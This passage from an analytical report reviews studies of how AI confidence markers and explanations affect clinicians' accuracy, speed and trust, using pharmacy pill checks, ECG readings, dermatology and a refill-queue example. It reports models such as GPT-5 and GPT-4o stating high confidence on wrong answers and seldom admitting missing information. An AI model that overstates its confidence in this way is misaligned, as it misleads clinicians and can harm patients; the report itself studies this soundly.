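Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the second-worst calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty, from an average ECE of 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A single cut-off for a whole hospital could therefore be safe for skin conditions but too lenient elsewhere, although the researchers did not control for question difficulty.

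An AI that is right 99% of the time and always states 89% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, but it is wrong only once in a hundred. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions will be confidently wrong. Counting confident errors directly gives a better idea of the danger. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a test on China's nurse licensing exam, GPT-4o gave 67 of its 71 wrong answers a confidence of 8 or higher. It rated 165 of its 166 right answers that highly too, so a badge based on those scores would have marked almost every answer green.

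A refill request may lack information the model needs, whereas exam questions normally include all of it. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to reproduce this difference with 500 questions from the same exam collection. They first added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at about 83% and its average confidence at about 80%. The warnings removed no information from the questions, so there was little reason for confidence to fall, but the researchers interpret its steadiness as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

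In their other test, which had more worrying results, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 81% of the time. Its average confidence across all the questions fell from about 81% to 69%, a much smaller drop than in its accuracy. GPT-4o chose a wrong option 62% of the time, with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to be wrong with a confidence above 80% (19% of questions against 43%).

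The test is a little unfair because it removed only the correct option and kept all the patient details. A model that could otherwise have answered correctly might have picked the closest remaining option. Even so, the results suggest that a designer can't rely on low confidence to show that something is missing.

Some newer models do better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 questions from outside medicine, some of which could only be guessed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 it would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. If a hospital switches to a cheaper model from the same company, its confidence marker could therefore become much less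 useful even though the screen looks the same.

### Confidence in the wording

The wording of a drafted message or recommendation conveys confidence even if the screen shows no confidence score. "Renew for 90 days" sounds surer than "renewal looks reasonable if her sodium is normal". In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models explained radiology findings for patients, and 88% of the worst-rated errors came with high confidence. According to the paper, only studies of readers can establish how this affects patients.

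In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Boie and colleagues, people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when those answers were hedged. This suggests that readers may trust a plain, confident sentence more than they should, but it doesn't show how a clinician would read the same sentence in a long queue. Hedging every recommendation wouldn't solve the problem, because clinicians could no longer use the hedges to tell doubtful items from the rest.

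OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. A model should express uncertainty when this would or should change what the user does, taking into account both the model's uncertainty and the harm a wrong answer could cause. This makes sense in a conversation, but it means that a hedge can signal either a doubtful answer or a dangerous subject, the same confusion that a single colour creates in a review queue.

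The Model Spec also tells models to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. A company building a review queue would have to ask for a number, and research on stated confidence gives it good reason to test that number before displaying it.

The document ranks results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In a refill queue, "no answer" would mean passing the request to the doctor without a recommendation. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option, GPT-5 seldom chose the equivalent of "no answer". In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks the model not to convey "more or less confidence than it actually has".

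These rules describe what the companies want from their models, which don't always follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's document a "north star" and say the company is still bringing its systems closer to it.

A more useful marker might name the missing information, as in an example from OpenAI's Model Spec. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The Model Spec rejects both a guess that it is ibuprofen and a flat refusal, and approves a reply that says the label is unreadable and asks for the drug's name. In a refill queue, the marker would name the missing laboratory results, like the line suggested earlier for the chlorthalidone request.

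## What confidence markers do to clinicians' accuracy and speed

The University of Michigan researchers who built the pill-checking tool tested their confidence chart on pharmacists. Their three papers on the results don't fully agree about whether the chart is a good idea.

### Two hundred bottles

Between January and May 2023, 30 US pharmacists each checked 200 bottles on their own computers. For every bottle, they compared a photograph of the pills with a reference image of the prescribed drug and pressed "accept" or "reject". They checked 100 bottles without AI. For the other 100, half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's advice, in the form of four boxes for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. Four green ticks meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject". The other half saw the same boxes plus the chart, which plots 50 predictions for each bottle. (The advice was on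 the screen from the start, unlike in a later pharmacist study that varied its timing.)

The AI would have made only one or two mistakes in 100 bottles at its normal accuracy, so the researchers added bottles it had got wrong. With these included, it identified 79% of the pills correctly. Its advice was right on 82 bottles out of 100, because it misidentified the pills in three bottles that held the wrong drug but still advised rejecting them. In each set of 100, 24 bottles held the wrong drug.

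Pharmacists made the right decision 91.3% of the time without AI, 93.1% with the advice and the chart, and 94.2% with the advice alone. The difference between the two groups with advice was fewer than 20 decisions in 1,500. The results look quite different when split by the advice the AI gave. The table shows the share of right decisions and the average time for each.

| AI's advice | Bottles | No AI | Advice alone | Advice and chart |
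|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct bottle (right) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2%, 5.08 s | 94.1%, 4.82 s |
| Reject a wrong drug (right) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8%, 6.33 s | 96.1%, 5.41 s |
| Reject a correct bottle (wrong) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2%, 9.28 s | 86.2%, 7.61 s |
| Accept a wrong drug (wrong) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7%, 7.72 s | 83.3%, 5.80 s |

The figures without AI are only a rough baseline because they cover all correct bottles and all wrong drugs in a different set of images. Lester and colleagues don't label the times they list, so the table matches them to the cases in the order of the rows in the paper's charts, which is the order that fits the paper's description of unaided times.

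### The two wrong approvals

Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart safeguards against bad advice to approve a wrong drug, because pharmacists with the chart rejected 83.3% of the bottles that came with such advice and those without it rejected 76.7%. But the study had only two such bottles, which every pharmacist saw. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

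The safeguard claim has another problem. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chart showed high certainty when the AI approved the wrong drug. The chart would not have warned the pharmacist, and anyone who took it at face value had more reason to accept the bottle. Any help the chart gave with these two bottles did not come from showing that the AI was unsure.

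It isn't clear that the wrong advice did any harm. Pharmacists without AI caught 81.2% of wrong drugs, which is between the two groups' results. That comparison may not be like for like, because the researchers chose these two bottles from the model's mistakes, and pills that the model misidentifies may well be harder for people too.

### Where the chart seemed to help

The chart group let fewer wrong drugs through overall. In 100 checks, the average pharmacist accepted 4.5 wrong drugs without AI, 2.3 with the advice alone and 1.2 with the chart. But nearly all of the difference between the two AI groups (14 of 16 decisions) came from bottles that the AI had rightly told them to reject. The better case for the chart is therefore that it reduced underreliance by helping pharmacists act on correct warnings. It did less to reduce overreliance on the AI's two wrong approvals.

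Clinicians also rejected more correct bottles, 5.7 per 100 checks compared with 3.5 when they saw the advice alone. That is about two extra rejections for each wrong drug stopped, which is worthwhile if a rejection only means looking again.

When wrong drugs are rare, the chart leads pharmacists to reject more correct bottles for each extra wrong drug they catch. Suppose that 15 bottles in 1,000 hold the wrong drug and the AI's advice is always right. At the trial's rates, pharmacists with the advice alone would accept 1.2 wrong drugs and reject 8 correct bottles, while those with the chart would accept 0.6 and reject 58. Each extra wrong drug caught would mean rejecting nearly 80 more correct bottles. If each rejection led to a 30-second recheck, that would be about 40 minutes of work. A pharmacy might still think this worthwhile, but it couldn't judge that from the trial's overall accuracy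 figures.

### Caution or closer attention

Lester and colleagues suggest that the chart led pharmacists to reject more bottles because it reminded them that the AI could be wrong, which made them more cautious whatever it advised. This fits three of the four rows in the table, but not the false alarms, where the AI told pharmacists to reject a correct bottle. General caution should have led to more rejections there too, but the chart group rejected 13.8% of these bottles and the other group 18.8%.

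Closer attention to doubtful bottles would explain the false alarms better. Kim and colleagues report that the chart was spread out, with mixed colours, for 16 of the 22 wrong drugs that the AI rejected. If a spread-out chart made pharmacists look again, the chart group should have done better on bottles the AI rejected rightly and on those it rejected wrongly, and it did. Across all the bottles the AI advised rejecting, the chart group made the right decision 92% of the time and the other group 87%.

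When the AI advised acceptance, accuracy was instead lower with the chart (94%) than without it (over 98%). The chart showed a solid green bar for every correct bottle that the AI accepted, yet pharmacists who saw it rejected 5.9% of those bottles, compared with 0.8% for pharmacists who saw only green ticks.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if a green chart encouraged people to stop checking. Without AI, pharmacists rejected 5.4% of correct bottles, so perhaps the chart group kept making its own judgement while the other group went along with the ticks. Or the chart group may have happened to include a few unusually strict pharmacists. Lester and colleagues give one unaided figure for all 30 participants, so we can't tell whether the two groups differed before they saw any advice.

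### Faster decisions and longer looks

The chart group was faster than the group with the advice alone in all four situations. Over the trial's mix of bottles, the chart group averaged about 5.4 seconds per bottle, compared with 6.1 seconds for the advice-alone group. Lester and colleagues also found that the chart group was faster than pharmacists without AI, except on false alarms, and that the advice alone never saved time.

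The time saved would be small in an ordinary pharmacy, where most bottles are correct and the AI accepts them. In those cases the chart group was only a quarter of a second faster, which adds up to about five minutes a week at an average community pharmacy.

The largest gap, nearly two seconds, was on the two wrong drugs that the AI approved, where a designer would least want people to speed up. The chart group was no less accurate on those bottles, but 30 decisions per group are too few to rule out a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

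Pharmacists in the chart group were also younger, at 36 on average, compared with 43 for those with the advice alone. One person in the chart group had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. Random assignment doesn't guarantee similar groups with only 15 people in each, and a difference in age or working habits could produce a time gap in every row.

Tsai and colleagues tracked the pharmacists' eyes through their webcams during the same trial. The pharmacists looked at the photograph of the dispensed pills for a median of 0.92 seconds with the chart and 0.80 seconds with the advice alone or no AI, but they still decided sooner with the chart. Time on the reference image hardly changed.

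These results are compatible because looking at the pills takes up only a small part of each decision. The median times for the two images, the tick boxes and the chart add up to roughly two seconds, while the average decision took about five. Adding medians is imprecise, but the gap is large. The rest of the time may have gone on reading the prescription, thinking or moving the mouse. A pharmacist could spend a tenth of a second more on the pills and still decide faster overall by saving half a second elsewhere.

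The two papers also summarise time differently. The reaction times are averages, which a few very slow decisions can raise. The gaze times are medians, and before calculating these, Tsai and colleagues removed outliers, which made up 18% of the trials without AI, 9% of those with the advice alone and 7% of those with the chart. Some slow decisions could therefore count in one paper but not the other. Neither paper tests these explanations.

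The researchers disagree about which design to use, although the two papers share several authors. Lester and colleagues favour the chart because they think it protects patients. Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer looks as extra mental effort and favour the plain tick boxes. But longer looks at the pills may be desirable in a checking task. We can't tell from the time alone whether people were taking a useful second look or were confused by the chart.

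In both AI groups, pharmacists looked at the tick boxes first in about 42% of trials, so they often saw the advice before the evidence. They rarely started with the chart (5%), but they looked at it last in half of the trials that included it. Without AI, they finished on the photograph of the pills in two thirds of trials. This fell to 48% with the advice alone and to 24% with the chart. Many pharmacists may have been using the chart to confirm a decision they had nearly made. That could help them catch a mistake when the chart shows doubt, but a green chart would only reassure them.

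### Trust after each bottle

Pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after each bottle. Kim and colleagues found that trust was higher in the chart group by the end of the session. The evidence is fairly weak, because the p-value of 0.04 came from a one-sided test and would be about 0.07 in the more usual two-sided test. Average trust over the whole session was 77 with the chart and 70 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

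The AI's mistakes lowered trust more than its correct advice raised it. When the AI approved a wrong drug, trust fell more among pharmacists who saw the chart than among those who saw only the advice, probably because the chart had made the AI look so certain. Losing trust after a confident error seems sensible. But pharmacists with the chart also lost trust when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug while looking unsure, which was less sensible. Those with the advice alone gained trust in that case.

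One pharmacist said of the display, "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down." Another found it easier to decide when the bar was all green. The colors directed the first pharmacist's attention, while the second may have been saving effort with good reason or starting to skip checks. A third thought the chart would be too much for people less comfortable with statistics.

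Pharmacists in the trial learned after each bottle whether they had decided correctly. In practice, pharmacists seldom find out so quickly, if at all, so they can't lower their trust in an AI after a confident error that nobody notices. If green charts still raised trust and mixed ones still lowered it without this feedback, trust would depend on how certain the AI looked rather than how often it was right. Vendors would then also have a commercial reason to show as little doubt as possible.

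### A certainty figure with no information in it

An older study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity, comes closest to testing a badly calibrated marker on clinicians. In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues asked 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff in 2019 to read 36 ECGs online, all presented with the same story of a 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. Participants had to say whether each ECG showed a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment, and 12 of the 36 ECGs did.

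Most of the ECGs came with a "computer certainty index" for a STEMI, which was low (0–20%), medium (30–60%) or high (80–100%). The researchers had generated the figures at random within these ranges. Compared with ECGs that had no index, the odds of a correct reading were about half as high when the index was high. Converting the paper's odds ratios into percentages gives the following:

| Certainty index | Correct readings |
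|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Low | 81% |
| Medium | 75% |
| High | 65% |

The paper's abstract nevertheless says that an index improved accuracy. By the paper's own counts, accuracy was lower with an index (1,868 of 2,535 readings correct, or 73.7%) than without one (574 of 727, or 79.0%). Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) repeat the mistaken claim in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, only two of which tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain an AI was. They describe this paper as finding that the index improved performance overall but that performance fell when certainty was high, possibly because of automation bias.

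The fall in accuracy at high certainty could mean that clinicians followed the suggested diagnosis, and not that high confidence stopped them from looking at the ECG. The index gave the computer's certainty that the patient had a STEMI, not the chance that its diagnosis was right. Two thirds of the ECGs showed no STEMI, so clinicians who believed the index would often have been wrong when it was high and right when it was low.

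But the odds of a correct reading were almost the same whether the index was correct or incorrect. If participants were simply following the index, they should have done much better when it was correct. Differences between the ECGs might explain both results. The number of readings at each level suggests that every participant saw the same index on a given ECG, so only about nine ECGs had a high index. If those nine were difficult, accuracy would have been low whatever the index was.

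Knoery and colleagues speculate that a low index made clinicians spend longer on the ECG trace, but they didn't measure time. The small gain over showing no index could also be due to chance. A better test would show the same ECG with a high index to some clinicians and a low index to others.

### Feeling surer

Other clinical studies have measured how confident clinicians feel when an AI's stated confidence is high. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, diagnosed images of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. They did this first with only the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its reasons and level of certainty as well. The screen described the certainty for each feature as "strong evidence" or "some evidence", based on calibrated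 scores.

When the screen showed the AI's certainty, clinicians rated their own confidence at 7.82 out of 10 if the AI was certain and 7.69 if it wasn't, a small but statistically significant difference. Their ratings also differed when they couldn't see the AI's certainty (7.54 against 7.47), probably because some lesions are easier for both people and software. Showing the certainty can therefore account for at most about 0.06 of the 0.13-point difference, and even that might come from the explanations or from seeing the images again.

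In a study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians' trust in the diagnosis was almost the same when the AI was certain (6.95) as when it was uncertain (6.96). The study compared clinicians' feelings at the two levels of certainty but not their accuracy, so it doesn't show whether they accepted more wrong diagnoses when the AI seemed sure. The display did raise clinicians' confidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest that calibration may have helped, because an earlier study with uncalibrated scores found no such rise, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

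In the second of the two studies in the review, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found no evidence that the AI's confidence level affected how sure physicians were of their diagnoses or how useful they thought the AI was. This is mildly reassuring, but people's reports don't always match their behavior. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, points out that clinicians may rely more or less on an AI while their stated confidence stays the same.

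Clinicians can also become more confident without examining anything further. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their classification, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The paper suggests this may be "passive reassurance". When they changed the classification, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed as to say that they trusted it more.

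Extra confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested it and 40% of the time when the AI was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI switched on, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence didn't track the AI's accuracy. The developers now plan to display the model's certainty, which could help if that certainty is lower when the model is wrong. The study doesn't establish whether it is.

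### Overreliance without a marker

Clinicians can rely heavily on wrong advice even when the screen shows no confidence marker. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

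The Michigan pharmacists resisted wrong advice far better than the mammogram readers. When the AI was wrong, they made the right decision about 81% of the time without the chart and 86% with it. Their task probably explains much of the difference, because checking a pill against a reference image takes less judgement than classifying a mammogram. The pharmacists also saw frequent mistakes and got feedback after each one. The trial therefore tested a confidence marker where overreliance was already modest. A marker might help more with readers like those in the mammogram experiment, or it might make their overreliance worse.

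*Augmentation or erosion?* also calls it plausible that language models' fluent, assured style increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### Pilots, vehicle operators and alarms

In a 2006 flight-simulator study by McGuirl and Sarter, cited by Knoery and colleagues, pilots were better at avoiding stalls when the display kept them updated on an automated system's confidence. They responded more flexibly when that confidence was low or changing. This is encouraging evidence that a marker can direct attention, but the pilots were dealing with one urgent problem and could watch the confidence change over time, whereas a doctor with 200 refills to review sees a single figure for each.

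Kim and colleagues describe another non-medical experiment, in which people chose routes for unmanned military vehicles with advice from an AI agent. They trusted the agent more when it gave its reasons, and more still when it also showed its uncertainty. This fits the higher final trust in the pharmacists' chart group and suggests that showing uncertainty may not make people more sceptical.

The closest research on overstated confidence is about alarms. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which a false alarm reduced trust more if the system had rated the danger as highly likely. This effect seems to occur only once people know about the error, and the experiments don't show how long a reviewer would keep believing an inflated confidence figure in a queue where errors are rarely discovered.

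### When a marker directs attention and when it licenses skipping

A marker can do both at once, by raising the catch rate on items with low confidence and lowering it on items with high confidence. If *g* is the share of errors that fall on high-confidence items, the marker improves the overall catch rate when

(1 − *g*) × gain on low-confidence items > *g* × loss on high-confidence items

Suppose a doctor would catch 80% of errors without confidence markers. With them, the doctor catches 95% of the errors on items marked as doubtful but only 40% of those on items marked as safe. Because the 40-point loss on safe items is larger than the 15-point gain on doubtful ones, the doctor catches fewer errors overall once more than 27% of the errors are on items marked as safe.

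In the earlier example of 800 green and 200 amber items, 29% of the AI's errors were in green items, so the doctor would catch about 79% of all errors, almost the same as the 80% without the marker. When the AI got slightly worse on green items, their share of the errors rose to 55%, and the doctor would catch 65% of all errors while working in exactly the same way. These catch rates are invented, because no study in this section measured both effects in a queue. A doctor who can't check everything starts from a catch rate much lower than 80%, and might still do better with a flawed marker than by choosing which items to check at random.

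The share of errors that come with a warning varies from one AI to another. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* looked at cases where wrong AI advice led doctors to change a correct assessment of the oesophagus, the tube from the throat to the stomach. The AI's output was unstable in 46% of these cases. The study didn't test a marker based on stability, but one might have warned the doctors about nearly half of the errors that misled them. It would have shown the others as safe.

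The steps a clinician must take to approve a high-confidence item matter as much as the number beside it. The Michigan pharmacists had to decide on every bottle separately, with the pills in view, and a green chart produced no visible increase in careless approvals. This doesn't show that green badges are safe in a queue where the evidence is in another part of the record and one button approves all the green items.

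A confidence marker is most likely to direct a doctor's attention when it marks a manageable number of items as low confidence and the doctor can quickly find the evidence to judge them. It is most likely to encourage doctors to skip checks when most items are marked high confidence and approving takes less effort than checking. The AI could be wrong and look certain about the chlorthalidone refill, as it could about the two bottles it wrongly approved. Most of the pharmacists caught the bottle errors because they could see the pills. The doctor reviewing the refill would have to find the discharge note, and a 98% confidence figure beside the refill gives the doctor a reason not to look for it.

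## Hidden reasoning, visible explanations and the time spent reviewing

An explanation of the recommendation could counter a misleading confidence figure by showing the doctor where to look, but it could also persuade them that there is nothing to find.

### Four ways to show the reasons for a refill

A queue could display the grounds for the chlorthalidone recommendation in four ways.

If the queue shows no reasoning, the row contains only "Renew for 90 days". To find the error, the doctor has to suspect one without a prompt, open the chart, look through the recent notes and come across the discharge summary. This is the 45-second check from the earlier example, and it could take longer for a doctor who doesn't know what to look for.

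When the reasoning is hidden behind a click, the row also has a link marked "Why?". Clicking it shows a line such as "regular fills for three years; patient reports no problems; no laboratory results available". The missing results are a good reason to open the chart, but only a doctor who already has doubts is likely to click the link and learn of them.

When the reasoning is always visible, the same line appears on the row itself. The doctor doesn't have to click, but now has 200 such lines to read. If most of them mention missing laboratory results, the doctor will soon stop noticing the phrase.

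When the screen shows source evidence beside each claim, the doctor also sees the underlying record. The words "regular fills for three years" would appear next to the pharmacy's list of dates, and the doctor could compare the two in a second or two. Here the list would confirm the claim, because the patient did collect the drug. The doctor would still have to notice that nothing on the screen came from the hospital.

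Source evidence works better when the AI makes a false or outdated claim. Suppose it recommends another refill because the patient's potassium is normal, but the result shown beside that claim is 14 months old. The doctor can spot the problem without opening the chart.

Visible reasoning also takes time to read. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* timed two clinicians who thought aloud while examining explanations of an AI's predictions about who needed hospital care. They spent an average of 17 seconds on the quickest type and over 30 seconds on the slowest. Thinking aloud probably slowed them down, but at 17 seconds each, 200 explanations would take nearly 57 minutes, longer than the doctor has for the whole queue.

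### How often people open hidden explanations

There are few figures on how often clinicians open hidden explanations. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put an AI's reasoning behind a button in an experiment with 22 clinicians, but they told the clinicians to examine the reasoning and don't report how many did.

The best figures come from outside medicine. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite studies in which people followed an AI's links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 online workers judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could click to open two documents of evidence for each claim in the same window. Of these workers, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

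Keeping the evidence in the same window probably helped, but the participants also had more time and more reason to look. They had up to five minutes for each of eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them. A doctor with 15 seconds per refill and an AI that is right 98% of the time might behave more like the people who ignored the links. A doctor who opened the reasoning for a random fifth of the 200 refills would, on average, open it for fewer than one of the four the AI got wrong.

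Interviews with clinicians also suggest that hidden reasoning will go unread. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with language models. The clinicians tended to scan an answer for a single detail that confirmed what they thought, then move on. They disliked layered or nested screens, and engaged more critically with visual layouts of the AI's reasoning, which they could inspect and compare quickly. The study is too small to establish how common these habits are.

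### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Researchers disagree about how explanations affect their readers. One view is that an explanation helps only if it makes checking the AI's answer less work than doing the task from scratch.

Much of the support for this view comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five studies, 731 people recruited online solved mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and in most of the studies the AI picked it 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

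In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced this overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the difference by how much effort the route saves. Small mazes are easy to solve, so following the AI's route saves almost none. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but people can check fairly quickly whether a highlighted route hits a wall.

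The same information didn't help when it took more work to use. When the AI gave its route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), participants accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. In the easiest version to check, the researchers turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer with this version, though only 15 people used it. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents, as the cost-of-checking formula would predict.

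Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) turned this idea into a general argument that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer usually doesn't. They compiled 29 earlier results from tasks such as predicting reoffending, detecting fake reviews and treating sepsis. They judged that the explanation made verification possible in five, and in all of these the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not do better than both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

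Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, so this striking pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. All five successes used mazes or question-answering tasks, and the sepsis study was among the failures.

Fok and Weld expect that explanations will rarely allow quick verification in medicine. For example, a heat map can show which part of a scan influenced an AI, but it doesn't establish that the patient has cancer. For refills, clinicians can quickly check some claims, such as "her last potassium was 3.9", against the laboratory report. But whether the drug is still safe for the patient is a judgement that could depend on anything in her record.

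The maze experiments were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. But the reasons for renewing the chlorthalidone are all true, so a doctor could verify each one and still approve the wrong refill.

### Explanations that raise trust

Explanations may instead mainly make people trust the AI more, whether or not it is right. Fok and Weld themselves cite several studies in which merely showing an explanation increased trust.

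*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test, in which 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians judged photographs of skin conditions in separate experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia DBMI, the biomedical informatics department of lead author Orson Xu. Each participant judged 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

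Members of the public judged whether a lesion was a melanoma. With written explanations, their accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 21 points when it was wrong. Both changes were larger than with any other type of explanation, and people tended to trust written explanations regardless of their quality. In the Columbia account, Xu says that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

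The physicians didn't follow this pattern. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, with or without a written explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, which lets them compare the explanation with what they already know.

That may be true, but wrong advice also couldn't reduce the physicians' accuracy much, because it was already low. Asked to name the disease from a photograph, without the patient's history, they were right only 11.5% of the time on their own. Xu and colleagues partly address this problem by giving the same task to medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

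The low starting accuracy also affects the study's measure of deference. A participant counted as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on images that the AI got right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of answering incorrectly on both images that the AI got wrong, and so could be labeled deferential.

Adding a written explanation to the AI's answer didn't clearly improve physicians' accuracy. The answer alone raised accuracy by about 26 points and the answer with an explanation raised it by about 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made physicians slightly more confident, which may have been justified, because their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

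The results are more worrying for a review queue, where clinicians see the recommendation first. When physicians saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before giving their own answer, the share labelled deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first. The order made no clear difference to their final accuracy.

Explanations may help more when a specialist can check them against the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

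### Evidence or an explanation

The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues tests both views at once, because all participants could open the evidence but only some received an explanation. One group saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. A second group also read why the AI had reached its verdict, and a third read why it was more or less certain. Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

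| | Opened all the evidence | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

People who were given an explanation read less of the evidence, as critics of explanations would fear, but they were not clearly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. The differences in the last two columns could all be due to chance.

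Perhaps the explanations were good enough summaries to replace some of the reading. Some participants also said that explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, especially when the explanation and the evidence didn't match. They could make that comparison only because they had opened at least some of the evidence. More trusting participants relied more on the explanations and less on the evidence.

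A doctor clearing a queue might not read enough evidence to notice a mismatch. The participants could also ask for more research without having to do it themselves, whereas a doctor who wants more information about a refill has to go and find it. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can reduce reading without increasing errors, but it doesn't establish that they would do so under a doctor's time pressure.

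### Four formats and 22 clinicians

Some designers would keep the explanation and change only its format. Chu and colleagues asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung conditions in 40 simulated cases each. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read a case, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could open its reasoning, shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with key phrases highlighted. The doctors then chose one of three possible diagnoses. The researchers also varied how often the AI was wrong.

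| Format | Correct diagnoses | Average time | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 s | 4.05 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 s | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 s | 4.17 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 s | 3.53 |

The format affected how long the doctors took but had no clear effect on their accuracy. The best and worst formats differed by only four correct answers out of 220 diagnoses each.

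The doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, and made about 31 mistakes in 880 diagnoses. That left little room for accuracy to improve, so the study could easily have missed the benefit of a format that helped doctors catch difficult errors. Overall accuracy also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show how often doctors caught the AI's errors.

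Every group received explanations, so the experiment can compare a flowchart with a table. It can't show whether either was better than no explanation, or how much time the doctors would have saved without one.

Flowcharts took about 17 seconds longer per case than tables, which would add nearly an hour to a queue of 200. The decision tree was the fastest format with the reliable AI, at 79 seconds, but took 107 seconds with the unreliable one. The time for tables rose much less, from 85 seconds to 91. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time verifying doubtful recommendations. If so, a slower format might sometimes be helping doctors check the AI, though it produced no visible gain in accuracy here.

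Doctors trusted highlighted text much more than tables but were about equally accurate with both. A hospital that chose the format its doctors trusted most would therefore learn very little about which format helps them catch errors.

### Where intensive-care doctors looked

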